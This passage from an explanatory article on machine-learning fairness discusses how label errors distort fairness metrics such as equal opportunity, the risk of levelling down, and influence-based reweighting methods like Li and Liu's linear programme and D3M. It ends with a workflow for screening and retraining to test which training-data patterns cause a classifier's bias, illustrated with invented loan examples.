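These errors don't change the measured scores. Deleting the 40 records had the same effect on the classifier however the people in them are labelled, and the gap is between age groups, which the coding error doesn't affect. But a pattern is meant to help an investigator decide where to look, and one who looked for a problem with older women's loans would be checking the wrong people. Fabris and colleagues conclude that interpretability studies on the original release are invalid. Two years after the correction, *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware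 machine learning* (2021) still splits the variable into sex and marital status and analyses sex as a protected attribute.

Errors in the test labels are worse, because they change the measured gap. Fabris and colleagues give the example of COMPAS, a dataset about defendants' risk of committing another crime. Its labels record whether police arrested a person again, which depends on where and how police patrol as well as on whether the person committed a crime. A model can therefore have equal true positive rates across groups on these labels and still treat the groups unequally.

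The same could happen with the bank branches that recorded women's late repayments as defaults. Suppose 20 women in the test set repaid, but the bank's files mark eight of them as defaulters. The classifier was trained on similar files, so it approves 11 of the other 12 women and none of the eight. The measured true positive rate for women is 11 out of 12, or 92%, but the real rate is 11 out of 20, or 55%. If the rate for men is 90%, equal opportunity shows no bias against women, so a search that relies on this metric can't find the records responsible for the real gap.

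### Closing a gap by making one group worse off

Even if the score is reliable and the description is correct, deleting the records may be a bad idea, because the gap also closes when the better-off group loses and nobody gains. Philosophers call this *levelling down*. In the extreme case, which Pradhan and colleagues mention, a classifier has no training data and treats everyone equally by guessing.

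Overall accuracy, which Surve and Pradhan report for every pattern, can fail to reveal that a deletion narrowed the gap between groups by harming one without helping the other. Suppose a deletion makes the classifier refuse 13 of the 118 older applicants it used to approve, and changes nothing for the younger ones. The gap narrows by 11 percentage points. If seven of the 13 would have repaid and six would have defaulted, the classifier makes just one more mistake than before. Accuracy then falls by only half a percentage point, although the seven who would have repaid have lost their loans.

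The deleted records may also be correct. Many of the police records accurately describe what officers did, including frisking people for no good reason. A developer might reasonably keep those records out of a model that predicts whom to frisk, but they are also evidence that the practice was discriminatory, so they should stay in the archive. In the income data, men with a bachelor's degree accounted for about half of a forest's gap. Unless their recorded incomes are wrong, deleting their records removes evidence of a real difference in pay from the training data. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the model is for, and it would make less sense in a study of pay inequality than in a system that decides who gets a loan.

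### Choosing records with accuracy in mind

Some methods take accuracy into account when they choose which records to remove. Li and Liu (2022), in *Achieving Fairness at No Utility Cost via Data Reweighing with Influence*, estimate two influences for each training record, one on a smooth version of the gap and one on the model's loss, both measured on a validation set. They then decide what fraction $w_i$ of each record's weight to take away:

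$$\min_w \sum_i w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i I_i^{\text{gap}} = -F, \quad \sum_i w_i I_i^{\text{loss}} \le 0, \quad 0 \le w_i \le 1$$

The method removes the least weight for which the estimates predict that the gap will close completely and the loss won't rise. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly.

Suppose the gap is 0.20 and there are two types of record. Removing a record of type A narrows the gap by 0.02 but raises the loss by 0.01. Removing one of type B narrows the gap by 0.01 and lowers the loss by 0.02. Removing ten records of type A would close the gap but raise the loss by 0.10. The smallest set that closes the gap without raising the loss has eight records of type A and four of type B. Removing them narrows the gap by 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and their effects on the loss cancel out.

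Li and Liu's reweighting is close to deletion, because the best solution of a linear programme with two such constraints generally keeps or removes each record entirely, except for at most two that get a partial weight. The main difference from Gopher is that the removed records need not share a pattern, so the method gives a developer less to investigate.

Li and Liu prove that a suitable set of weights exists under fairly mild conditions, but the guarantee holds only according to the influence estimates, and the weights may narrow the gap without closing it. To allow for errors in the group estimates and in the smooth version of the gap, they adjust the constraints on the validation set, retrain with the chosen weights, and measure the results on separate test data. On several tabular datasets, this achieved good fairness for equal opportunity without losing accuracy "in most cases". Statistical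 parity is harder to achieve because, when the groups really do repay at different rates, even a perfect classifier violates it. Closing the gap completely must then eventually reduce accuracy.

The equality in the first constraint guards against overshooting. If the programme instead made the gap as small as possible, it could push the value below zero and disadvantage the other group. Ganesh and colleagues saw something similar when they combined two remedies, giving extra weight to under-represented groups and balancing the last batches of the training run. The network became substantially unfair to the majority.

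Other methods use influence to reweight the training data of neural networks. *FairIF* (2022) needs people's group labels only in the validation set, which helps when a company has no record of its customers' race. Across eight datasets and six network designs, it achieved better trade-offs between fairness and accuracy than the methods it was compared with. In tests on seven datasets, *IFFair*, which reduces the difference in influence between groups, did better than earlier ways of adjusting the data.

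*Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)* (2024) aims instead to raise accuracy for the group on which the model does worst. It uses datamodels, the regressions fitted to many retrained networks, to find and remove the training examples that most reduce this accuracy. Levelling down can't improve this measure, because making the other groups worse doesn't help the worst-off group. But a model could be equally accurate for two groups and still approve far fewer people in one of them, so worst-group accuracy can't replace statistical parity or equal opportunity.

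The usual way to protect small groups is to balance the data by discarding records from larger groups until all are the same size. On CelebA-Age, a celebrity photo task, D3M achieved higher worst-group accuracy than balancing while removing 2.4 times fewer examples. D3M also has a version that needs no group labels. These results suggest that a few particular records can cause much of a model's bias, which is consistent with the SubCure result that individually chosen records can have a larger effect than much bigger patterns.

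### Correcting or collecting records

As *On the Cause of Unfairness* (2023) points out, methods like Li and Liu's are limited to removing or reweighting training samples. If the records contain mistakes, correcting them is usually better. In the bank example, 80 of the 100 women's records came from the two careless branches. Deleting those 80 leaves 20 women, 18 of whom repaid. The model learns the correct rate of 90%, but from so few people that the standard error is nearly 7 points. If staff instead check the 80 files and correct the false defaults, the model can learn from all 100 women, and the standard error falls to 3 points.

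Checking a pattern's records against the original files is realistic when the pattern is small. Gopher's top pattern in German Credit has 40 records, which one person could check in a day or two if the files still existed. The top pattern in Adult has nearly 8% of the data, or thousands of records, so an investigator would need to check a random sample. If 10% of the labels in a pattern are wrong, a sample of 50 records has a 99.5% chance of including at least one wrong label. It also helps to check 50 records from outside the pattern, without telling the reviewer which are which, because a 10% error rate explains little if the rest of the data has the same rate.

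Collecting more records is the better choice when a group is small and its existing records are correct. Predictions for small groups are also the least stable, so new data could reduce the variation between training runs as well as the bias. Collecting records takes longer than deleting them, and it doesn't help if the new records come from the same faulty process, such as files bought from another branch whose staff made the same mistake.

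### Screening first, then retraining

The practical compromise is to use estimates to shortlist patterns and then retrain several times without each one. Suppose the shortlist has ten patterns, and the variation between runs requires eight runs without each pattern and eight with the full data. At 10 seconds per run, roughly the time for Gopher's small network on Adult, these 88 runs take about 15 minutes. Giving eight runs to each of 2,770 candidates would take more than 60 hours.

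The developer needs separate sets of data for training, the search, and the final scores. The list should also include a few random subsets of the same sizes, to show how much the gap changes when the deleted records have nothing in common. Because the estimates can miss overdetermined causes, groups that are already suspected, such as branches A and B together, are worth adding whatever their estimated scores.

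The results should show what happened to each group. Here are invented averages for two patterns, X and Y, with 1,000 older and 1,000 younger people in the final test set:

| | Original model | Without X | Without Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older people approved | 80% | 76% | 66% |
| Older people who would repay, approved | 92% | 90% | 76% |
| Accuracy for older people | 83% | 84% | 73% |
| Younger people approved | 60% | 68% | 58% |
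| Younger people who would repay, approved | 77% | 86% | 75% |
| Accuracy for younger people | 75% | 79% | 74% |
| Gap in approval rates | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Responsibility | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Patterns X and Y both have a responsibility of 0.6. Without X, the model makes fewer mistakes about both groups, and many more of the younger people who would repay get a loan. This makes X a good candidate for deletion, or for correction if its records turn out to be wrong. Y may still be worth investigating, but deleting it would make the model less accurate for both groups and reduce the number of people approved in each.
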